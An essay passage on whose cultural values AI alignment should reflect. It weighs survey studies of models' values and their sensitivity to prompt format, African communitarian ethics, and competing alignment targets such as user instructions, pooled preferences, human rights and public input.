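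A high score on AfriNORM shows that a model can identify a norm, but not that it would follow the norm when giving advice. The test also allows only one right answer per question, even on what women may do, where Nigerian women of different generations and cities may well disagree.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared AI models' advice with local values in ten countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten dilemmas, such as whether an eldest child should take a job abroad when ageing parents need help. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The study reports that the advice was more individualist than local values in nine of the ten countries, and that the gap was by far the largest in Nigeria.

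The comparison with local values is unreliable. Jeripity Venkata takes four of his five measures of local values from survey items that he labels authority, gender roles, divorce and obedience. Wedgwood and colleagues list two of the same item numbers under institutional trust, one under traditional authority and one under gender equality. The Nigerian gap may therefore come from comparing advice about marriage with answers to a different question.

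The scores for the advice itself don't depend on those labels. Without any mention of a country, the advice scored about 4.2. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score to about 3.8, which is still on the individualist side of the scale. One of the scoring models also rated all three advisers between 4.4 and 4.6 on support for personal autonomy. So the models seem to favour the individual's own choice and to adjust only partly for a Nigerian user, although the test used only ten dilemmas and no Nigerian judged the answers.

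Whether this is a fault depends on the dilemma. In one, a husband wants his wife to give up her career. In another, relatives tell someone who has been severely anxious for almost a year not to see a therapist. Gyekye lets people reject a custom they find undignified, and Metz would say these relatives are failing to show solidarity. Advice to keep the job or see the therapist scores as individualist, but either philosopher could give it. The eldest child's dilemma is a better test of communal ethics, because the parents' need is real.

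Models may also overstate culture's influence on people's choices. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared people and models in situations where a cultural norm could conflict with a personal preference, and found that models were better at judging the norm than at predicting what people would choose. Some models gave culture too much weight and others too little. An assistant that relied too heavily on the generalization that Nigerians value family could press a Nigerian user to make a sacrifice that most Nigerians in her position would refuse.

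### How a change of format can move a model across the map

Khan and colleagues challenge the use of surveys to measure models' values. They tested five leading models of late 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answers, so that "very important" was sometimes option 1 and sometimes option 4, or asked for the answer's text instead of its number. Although neither change affects what the question means, the models' average answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model appears to resemble.

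They found similar instability when models made decisions instead of stating opinions. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting styles, for example individualist and collectivist, and the models chose the letter they preferred. Their preference between those two styles changed significantly when the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant. When the models rated each letter separately instead of comparing them, the assigned role made no significant difference. Some measurements are therefore more stable than others, but a researcher has to try several formats to find out which.

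Mazeika and co-authors reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, when made to choose between two options, valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and Chinese lives above American ones. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whose life it would rather save, using people from 11 countries. When they offered four answers, each favouring one person, the model ranked the countries unequally. When they added a fifth, "no preference", it chose that answer every time. A forced choice is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o has a ranking of nations that would affect its ordinary answers, though it can still reveal a bias that would matter if a system had to choose, as in the Moral Machine.

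Khan and colleagues also tried to make models answer like people from particular countries. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were about six times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. With an optimised prompt, they were still nearly twice as far. This seems to contradict the later finding that models predict national answers well. Besides the age of the models, one reason may be that a country's position averages many people, while a model playing one person gives one answer per question. A real Nigerian could also be far from the Nigerian average. Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the whole spread of answers.

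Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the mapping exercise with 12 models, most of them small or no longer current. For each model and question, they added up how much the answer varied between repeated runs and between 30 wordings of the prompt, then compared the total with how much the models differed from one another. The variation was larger than the differences between models in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative could move a model by up to 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other on their version of the map. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its most common answer in 25 of 29 wordings of the question about whether homosexuality is justifiable.

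### What survives the critique

The general direction of the early finding still holds. With a neutral prompt, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including Chinese ones, fell in its self-expressive half. Their noise ratio doesn't undermine this result, because it compares models with each other. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the differences between them would be tiny and the ratio high, even though the shared lean was real. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a Western-leaning default persists when the prompt names no culture. However, the self-expressive half of the map includes much of Latin America, so a model that falls there isn't necessarily Western.

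*The Culture Within* (2026) examined how models represent countries internally instead of relying on their stated opinions. Across 903 pairs of countries, those that a model represented as similar tended to have similar survey answers, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.52 depending on the model, compared with 0.25 for geographical distance alone. Models have therefore learned something about how values vary around the world, even if asking a single question is an unreliable way to reveal it.

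Studies can rarely support precise claims, such as that one company's model is "closer to Kenya" than another's, because few test several question wordings, answer orders and languages. Differences between languages need particularly careful interpretation. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the weight models gave different moral values in their reasoning changed with the language of the prompt. Such a change could reflect cultural knowledge, but for African languages it could also reflect poor comprehension.

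People and models can also give the same answer for different reasons. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that PaLM, an older Google model, gave restrictive answers on abortion that were close to Nigerian ones but seemed to follow American patterns of opinion. Two people who both oppose abortion may disagree about what would change their minds, and an assistant that reasons like the wrong person will give bad advice in unusual cases.

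### Common opinions and considered ones

If a model's answers perfectly matched opinion in Senegal, they would include an objection to having a gay neighbour. Wedgwood and colleagues say that a close match with a survey does not make a model morally correct, and that the survey answers are not a social ideal. The same applies to opinions that are common in Stockholm. Anyone who argues on ethical grounds that others may exclude the neighbour has to give him a reason, and the percentage of people who object to him is not a reason.

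Surveys can test factual claims that ethical theories rely on. Metz calls his theory African because he believes that twelve moral judgements are widespread south of the Sahara. Researchers could ask Kenyans and Zambians whether it is wrong to outvote a minority when more discussion might have produced agreement. If most said no, Metz would have less reason to call his theory African, but he could still be right that outvoting the minority is wrong.

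Averaging people's answers can also produce a view that nobody holds. If half a village rates divorce 1 (never justifiable) and the other half rates it 10 (always justifiable), the average is 5.5, and a model trained to give that answer would represent no one. Where one group is larger, a model that followed it would have the same problem with minorities as the 70/30 vote on school fees.

People's answers may not match what they do. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reviews research on the gap between attitudes and behaviour, including two experiments in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. For example, a man may tell an interviewer that family comes first and then ignore his brother's calls. He may be a hypocrite, or he may be ashamed to say he has no money. Neither his survey answer nor a record of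 his calls would show which.

Even people who answer sincerely and consistently usually do so alone with an interviewer or a screen. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that groups who deliberate may reach different results from people asked one at a time. For Wiredu, discussion turns separate opinions into something a community can own. Researchers can study this on a large scale. In 2015, researchers brought about 400 randomly chosen Tanzanians to Dar es Salaam for two days to discuss what the country should do with its natural gas. A developer could do the same with the nurse's question, provided that the discussion included the cousins and uncles who depend on the money as well as the nurses.

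## Can an alignment target be culturally neutral?

A company that serves Tanzanians, Danes and Senegalese with one model can't match all their opinions, however well it surveys them. It might instead hope for an alignment target that is neutral between their ideas of the good. Very few developers claim to have one, but several make claims that a reader could easily mistake for claims of neutrality.

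### Who says their model is neutral?

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with the statement that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." To test this, the company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from angry liberal to angry conservative. A GPT-5 model graded the answers for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the tested model's own. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show any sign of bias, though even the reference answers the company wrote to illustrate objectivity did not get a perfect score.

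OpenAI took the topics for its bias tests from the platforms of the major American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting and gender roles. It tested in American English first, then reported early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, and inferred that its method works globally. That inference is weak because the sides of a debate differ between Ghana and Ohio, even when answers are one-sided in the same way. Democrats and Republicans both largely take private ownership of land for granted, so a model could be perfectly balanced between them and still be heavily biased on whether a chief may reallocate a widow's field.

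Edelman and colleagues come closer to claiming cultural neutrality. They want to align AI systems and institutions with what people value "without imposing a particular vision of individual or collective flourishing". They compare their "thick" models of value to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to say what they like. Yet they also want to use these models to distinguish real values, such as love and responsibility, from addictions and passing fads. Someone who says that gambling gives his life meaning would dispute this distinction.

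Other companies make more modest claims. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, the model should use neutral terms and present several perspectives where no empirical or moral consensus exists. This even-handedness is a rule of conduct much like a civil servant's, and a business can switch parts of it off, for instance to let students practise one-sided debating. Anthropic also wants many people "across ethical traditions" to find Claude sensible and culturally savvy, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Someone can have firm values and still seem sensible to a Catholic, a Confucian and a follower of Metz.

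### Four senses of neutrality

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of the good. Their distinctions fit AI with small changes:

- A target is neutral in aim if its developer doesn't intend to favour one idea of the good over another.
- It is neutral in justification if the reasons for choosing it don't assume that one idea of the good is better.
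- It is neutral in procedure if the way people choose it gives no idea's supporters an advantage.
- It is neutral in effect if every idea of the good remains about as easy to live by, and as attractive, as before.

Suppose a ministry gives every secondary school in northern Ghana an AI tutor that works only in English. Officials chose English because it was cheaper, not because they had anything against Dagbani, and parents voted for the plan. Ten years later, fewer children can read Dagbani. The policy was arguably neutral in every sense except its effect on the two languages.

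In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls hoped that a just state could be neutral in aim, within the limits of justice. He rejected neutrality of effect as impracticable, because any set of institutions will help some ways of life spread and cause others to fade. Kymlicka similarly defends neutral justification but not neutral consequences.

The philosopher Joseph Raz doubted that neutrality was worth having. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he discussed Alan Montefiore's example of two quarrelling children who each ask their father for help. If the father stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win, but if he helps the younger one enough to even the odds, he has interfered. Raz also argued that some good options exist only when a whole society supports them. A couple can't create monogamous marriage by themselves, because it depends on a culture and institutions that recognise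 it.

Communitarians can draw their best objection to neutral targets from Raz's argument, although he was a liberal who prized autonomy. Unlike spending one's own salary, deciding by consensus or raising a cousin's children requires other people to take part. A target that simply leaves everyone free to choose may therefore favour the ways of life that need the least cooperation.

Unlike a state, a company can't imprison anyone, and an unhappy user can try another chatbot, so a partisan model might be no more troubling than a partisan newspaper. This defence weakens when only a few companies supply the models, or when a ministry chooses one model for all its schools.

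None of the six main candidates is neutral in all four senses.

| Target | Aim | Justification | Procedure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions | Largely neutral | Not neutral: it relies on personal agency | Not neutral: the company sets the limits | Not neutral: acting alone gets easier |
| Pooled preferences | Largely neutral | Not neutral: it treats the good as what individuals want | Neutral between raters, not between ideas | Not neutral: common views gain ground |
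| Human rights | Deliberately not neutral | Possibly neutral: several traditions support them | Partly neutral: most of Africa had no vote in 1948, but nearly all its states accepted them later | Not neutral: some customs become harder to keep |
| Shared AI principles | Unclear until someone ranks them | Possibly neutral | Not neutral: rich countries and companies wrote most of them | Depends on the ranking |
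| Adapting to each culture | Neutral between cultures, not within them | Not neutral: it assumes inherited norms should guide people | Not neutral: someone picks each culture's representatives | Not neutral: local majorities get stronger |
| Public input | Largely neutral | Partly neutral: it assumes people count equally | Partly neutral: the company asks the questions and keeps the last word | Not neutral: minority views may drop out |

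### Following the user's instructions

OpenAI defends this target as a way to avoid telling people what to do. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) said that it puts as many rules as possible at a level users can override, even implicitly, to "avoid being paternalistic". For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. The October 2026 version, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants or what society should choose. The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but the user decides.

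Helping each user pursue her own goals is about as neutral an aim as an alignment target can have, since the same assistant will help a monk and a gambler. But the justification for this aim isn't neutral, because it gives each person authority over her own life, while Menkiti would want to start from her obligations. A communitarian would also object that, under this aim, other people count only if the user cares about them.

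The effects go beyond any single message. A young man who once needed his uncle's help to write to his landlord can now ask a chatbot, so the uncle never hears about the eviction. OpenAI's defenders can reply that the young man is free to involve his uncle, and that somebody must have the final say. Giving it to the company or "the community" instead of the user could endanger a woman with a violent family. That is a strong defence of the aim, but it doesn't address the effects, because the young man still wouldn't need his uncle's help, whatever instructions the chatbot was given.

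OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In those situations the alignment target is something other than instructions, and a critic can ask whose values it contains.

### Pooling preferences

Adding up raters' choices is not neutral, even if each choice counts the same, because a company needs some idea of what matters before it can pick the questions. Edelman and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many pairs of answers it could ask about. If it asks only whether an answer should be blunt or polite, it will learn nothing about raters' views on family land.

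Communitarians object more deeply that pooled preference data leave out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above the removal of hateful posts and another does the reverse, the data record only the two rankings, so a disagreement about how people should live together looks like a difference in taste. Defenders of pooling can answer that when people can't agree on who is wise, counting them equally is the fairest option left. But this makes the procedure neutral between people, not between ideas, because training can almost eliminate an idea that 30% of raters hold. *Justice After Identity* (2026) sensibly concludes that preferences are evidence about what an AI system should do, but not the final standard.

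The training technique can favour some moral theories too. Gabriel doubts that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then load in whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a score, which suits utilitarianism because it aims to maximise total welfare. Rights are harder to express that way because they forbid certain acts even when those acts would raise the total. Gabriel wrote this in 2020, and his point is weaker now that companies also train models on written prohibitions.

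### Human rights

People have criticized human rights as Western since before the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. In 1947 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association warned that a declaration must not merely state the values of Western Europe and America. Only four African countries were UN members when the General Assembly voted. Egypt, Ethiopia and Liberia voted for the declaration, and South Africa, whose new government was introducing apartheid, abstained. Most other Africans lived under colonial rule and had no vote. Almost all independent African states later accepted human rights, and they added duties and peoples' rights in the African Charter.

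Human rights are not neutral in aim, nor should they be, because they are meant to defeat ideas of a good life such as the slave-owner's. Their best claim to neutrality is that people with different moral views can each justify them on their own terms. Gabriel reports that scholars have found support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Some people support rights because they hold life sacred, others because they see rights as a contract with the state or a tested way to prevent suffering. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, in which people accept shared principles for different moral reasons.

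A communitarian critic would say that a right sets one person against everybody else, and that an assistant trained to think in rights would encourage a daughter to treat her family as an opponent. A defender of rights can point to Article 29 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states that everyone has duties to the community because a person can develop fully only there. This is consistent with Gyekye's view. Rights to worship, assemble and join a union also protect groups from governments.

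Human rights have a different weakness as an alignment target. Gabriel notes that they mainly govern what states owe individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a chatbot. No human right settles whether the nurse should pay her cousin's fees, for example. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most decisions open. Rights to food, housing and schooling would give a developer more guidance, but fewer people accept them in practice.

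### One list of principles, many rankings

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 AI ethics documents in 2019 and reported that they were converging globally on five principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. In 2023 Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and co-authors reviewed 200 documents and found at least 17 recurring principles, with transparency again the most common. A company could perhaps adopt a list that so many institutions agree on and claim to favour no culture.

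These counts overstate the agreement, because institutions copy from one another and the 84 documents are not independent. According to Gabriel, companies and private industry produced the largest share of the documents Jobin's team reviewed, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America were underrepresented. Solidarity appeared in only six documents, so the lists rarely even mention a relational idea of the good.

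People who share a real overlapping consensus would also have to reach the same verdict in most cases. Gabriel welcomes disagreement about why a principle matters, but sees a problem when people disagree about what it means or whom it covers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same problem with "helpful, honest and harmless", the best-known short list of values for language models, because people interpret such values differently.

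Ranking principles causes even more trouble than agreeing on what they mean. Five principles can be ranked in 120 ways, and seventeen in about 356 trillion. The ranking can change from case to case, but someone has to choose one in each hard case. Suppose a county uses an AI system to award school bursaries. One official wants to publish every applicant's family income so that neighbours can expose a lie. Another wants to keep it secret so that poor children aren't humiliated. Both can sincerely endorse the same list of principles, including fairness, transparency and privacy.

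Rawls added that people must support a consensus for moral reasons. Otherwise it is only a truce, which lasts until one side is strong enough to break it. A government that endorses transparency but exempts its police from it shows that its commitment is limited. The lists that Jobin's and Corrêa's teams studied therefore look more like a shared vocabulary than an overlapping consensus. *Justice After Identity* describes a similar danger in models' answers, which may reconcile opponents in polished prose without deciding whose interests must give way.

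The evidence of consensus is better for some specific prohibitions. Anthropic lists seven things that Claude must never do, including helping to make weapons capable of mass killing and producing sexual material involving children. It justifies these prohibitions partly by "widely accepted values". Menkiti, Kant and a utilitarian would all reject such acts, though for different reasons, and the prohibitions are specific enough that all three would usually agree on whether an act violates them. But the prohibitions leave almost all of a model's other behavior unrestricted.

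Anthropic's guidance on political power is less neutral. When Claude assesses whether someone's power is legitimate, it should ask whether elections, courts, a free press or institutional oversight can check that power. This standard is not exclusively Western, although defenders of one-party states or absolute monarchies would say it is. Wiredu designed his no-party system to hold rulers to account, and classical Muslim jurists held that a ruler's acts were valid only if they served his subjects' welfare.

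Honesty has partisan effects too. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which training models to be more truthful moved their answers to the left, probably because the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change fits liberal positions better. A model that gave false claims equal weight could look more neutral, but it would mislead its users. If a developer can't make a model both truthful and neutral in its effects, it should choose truthfulness.

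### Fitting the model to each culture

If one list can't suit everyone, a company could build a different model for each culture, or one model that adapts. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. The model could present the whole range of reasonable answers, let users steer it towards a chosen outlook, or give each answer as often as a particular population would.

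Matching a population's views is useful for predicting survey results but dangerous for giving advice, because the model would repeat common prejudices, such as objections to gay neighbours. Presenting a range of answers is safer, although someone must decide which are reasonable enough to include. Letting users choose the model's outlook respects them most, but this is largely a return to following instructions.

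Automatically adapting a model to each user's culture appeals most to governments but has the most serious problems. For example, a woman born in Nairobi to Somali parents might live in Minneapolis and ask in English how to tell her father that she is marrying a Christian. Kenyan, Somali, Muslim and American norms could all apply. She might get different advice depending on whether the model relied on her language, her location or her name, so whoever writes the rule for classifying her largely decides what advice she gets.

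The company must also decide who speaks for the culture. If it asks the government, it gets the official view, and if it uses surveys, it gets the majority's. Either way it leaves out the views of dissenters, who may most need an outside opinion. Gabriel adds that a community's support for an oppressive practice doesn't justify it, so a company may have to build in limits that local opinion rejects. He also doubts that anyone can divide a global technology neatly along national borders.

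A radical communitarian might welcome a model that reinforces local norms. Gyekye should object, because he thinks people can examine and reject their customs. If an assistant told a million young Ghanaians each week what "their culture" expects, it could slow the criticism through which cultures change. Defenders of adaptation can fairly reply that a model with one worldwide default does the same on a larger scale.

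Adaptation works best for manners and facts. A model's answers should reflect that a Yoruba user may expect young people to greet elders first, that a Kenyan widow has particular legal rights, and that a family meeting may come before an operation. None of this requires the model to decide for the user whether the family is right.

### Letting the public write the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that a model trained on this constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did equally well at language and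 mathematics. It also tended to reframe contentious topics positively where the other model refused.

These results show that public rules don't have to make a model worse. They don't show cultural neutrality, because all the participants lived in one country and the bias test was built around American stereotypes. Participants also disagreed about whether AI should put the common good above individual rights or individual liberty above collective welfare. A method that keeps only widely supported statements leaves the company to settle that dispute.

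OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) was more international. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Kenya and South Africa, each reviewed 5 to 20 sensitive requests and ranked four possible answers to each request. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

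The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it appears. OpenAI chose the requests and generated the answers, about a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English. The company acknowledges that its ranking model had already learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether they approved of the final changes.

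A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), shows how minority views can be lost when criteria are condensed. It contains about 15,000 criteria that the same participants used to judge answers to 986 requests, and a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full set, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless asked, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The shorter version includes criteria for a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, but drops those for Islamic context and an explanation of local gender roles.

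A Senegalese Muslim could reasonably call the result partisan, since it keeps equality as everyone's concern and drops religion. A defender of the result could reply that the user asked about economics, and that a question about having several wives calls for some mention of the wives' position. Both have a point, but the English requirement would have excluded most people in rural Senegal, where Wolof is widely spoken and French is the language of officials. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the pool's dominant perspectives.

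Scores based on these criteria matched an individual's preference between two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A rule drawn from a crowd can therefore represent its combined view better than the views of most people in it.

Wider recruitment would help but is difficult. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that most of the teams the company funded struggled to recruit people with poor digital access. Some found that participants recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. Li warns that participation also puts the work on communities, so those with strong local institutions may get better-aligned systems than those without.

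Communitarians would object most to how people took part. Participants voted on short statements in Anthropic's exercise and ranked answers alone in OpenAI's. Neither was deliberation as Wiredu understood it, and OpenAI agrees that people need more context and time to deliberate. Asking 1,000 people and publishing their answers, as OpenAI did, is fairer than leaving everything to its staff, but both companies decided what to ask and what to do with the answers.

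### Taking a side without relativism

Even if no target is neutral, that doesn't imply relativism, the view that each culture should judge AI by its own standards and nobody can criticise anyone else's. A doctor who treats cholera isn't neutral between customs that spread it and customs that don't, but she has good reasons that she can explain to anyone. Relativism would also take away the critics' best argument. If right and wrong depended on culture, a Californian company that imposed its values on Ghanaians would be acting rightly by its own standards.

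Wiredu offers an African defence of universal ethics in *Cultural Universals and Particulars* (1996). He argues that people from different cultures can understand and translate one another, which would be impossible if they had no concepts or ways of reasoning in common. In ethics, he defends a principle he calls sympathetic impartiality, which holds that people should give due weight to the interests of others by imagining themselves in their place. He thinks no human community could survive if everyone ignored this principle. Many other rules, such as those on greetings, dress or funerals, are customs that can differ without anyone being wrong.

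Wiredu knew that Europeans had often passed off their own customs as universal morality. He thought Africans should respond by examining each claim rather than giving up on universals. One of his methods was to restate a philosophical problem in an African language. In Akan, for instance, the claim that truth is agreement with fact becomes almost empty, because the same expression means both "true" and "a fact". He concluded that some problems depend on the language people think in. An AI company could test its principles this way. If "respect the user's autonomy" became strange or trivial in Akan, the company would have reason to ask what it had assumed.

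Sympathetic impartiality has limits. The nurse can imagine being her cousin and still not know how much of her salary to give him. A man may imagine being his wife and conclude that he would happily obey. The principle requires him to consider her interests as she experiences them, but it doesn't guarantee that he will understand them correctly.

Gabriel is more cautious, and thinks it very unlikely that any existing theory captures all of moral truth. Even if one did, he argues, its supporters could not convince everyone else with evidence and reasoning alone, so building it into powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. He therefore looks for principles that are fair rather than true. One way to find them is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel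 expects that they would want AI to be safe and suggests, more tentatively, that they would also want it to be open to human control and to help the worst off.

Gabriel's use of the veil of ignorance is not neutral either, because it starts from the idea that people are free and equal. An elder who thinks his word should count for more than a young woman's would reject that. A communitarian could add that someone who has forgotten her family, faith and language is hardly a person who can choose at all. Gabriel's best reply is that the veil is only a test for bias. The elder can keep his beliefs, but he has to defend a rule about women as if he might turn out to be a woman.

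Wiredu would say that the elder is mistaken about morality, while Gabriel would say only that the elder can't fairly impose his view. In practice they would often agree. Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells a chatbot that her relatives have arranged her marriage and she is frightened. The chatbot should tell her where she can safely get help, even if most of her village supports the match. Wiredu could defend this by asking the villagers to put themselves in her place, Gabriel by arguing that nobody behind the veil of ignorance would risk such a rule, and Gyekye by appealing to her dignity. If she were 25 and happily engaged, and asked which family should pay for the wedding, the chatbot could follow local custom.
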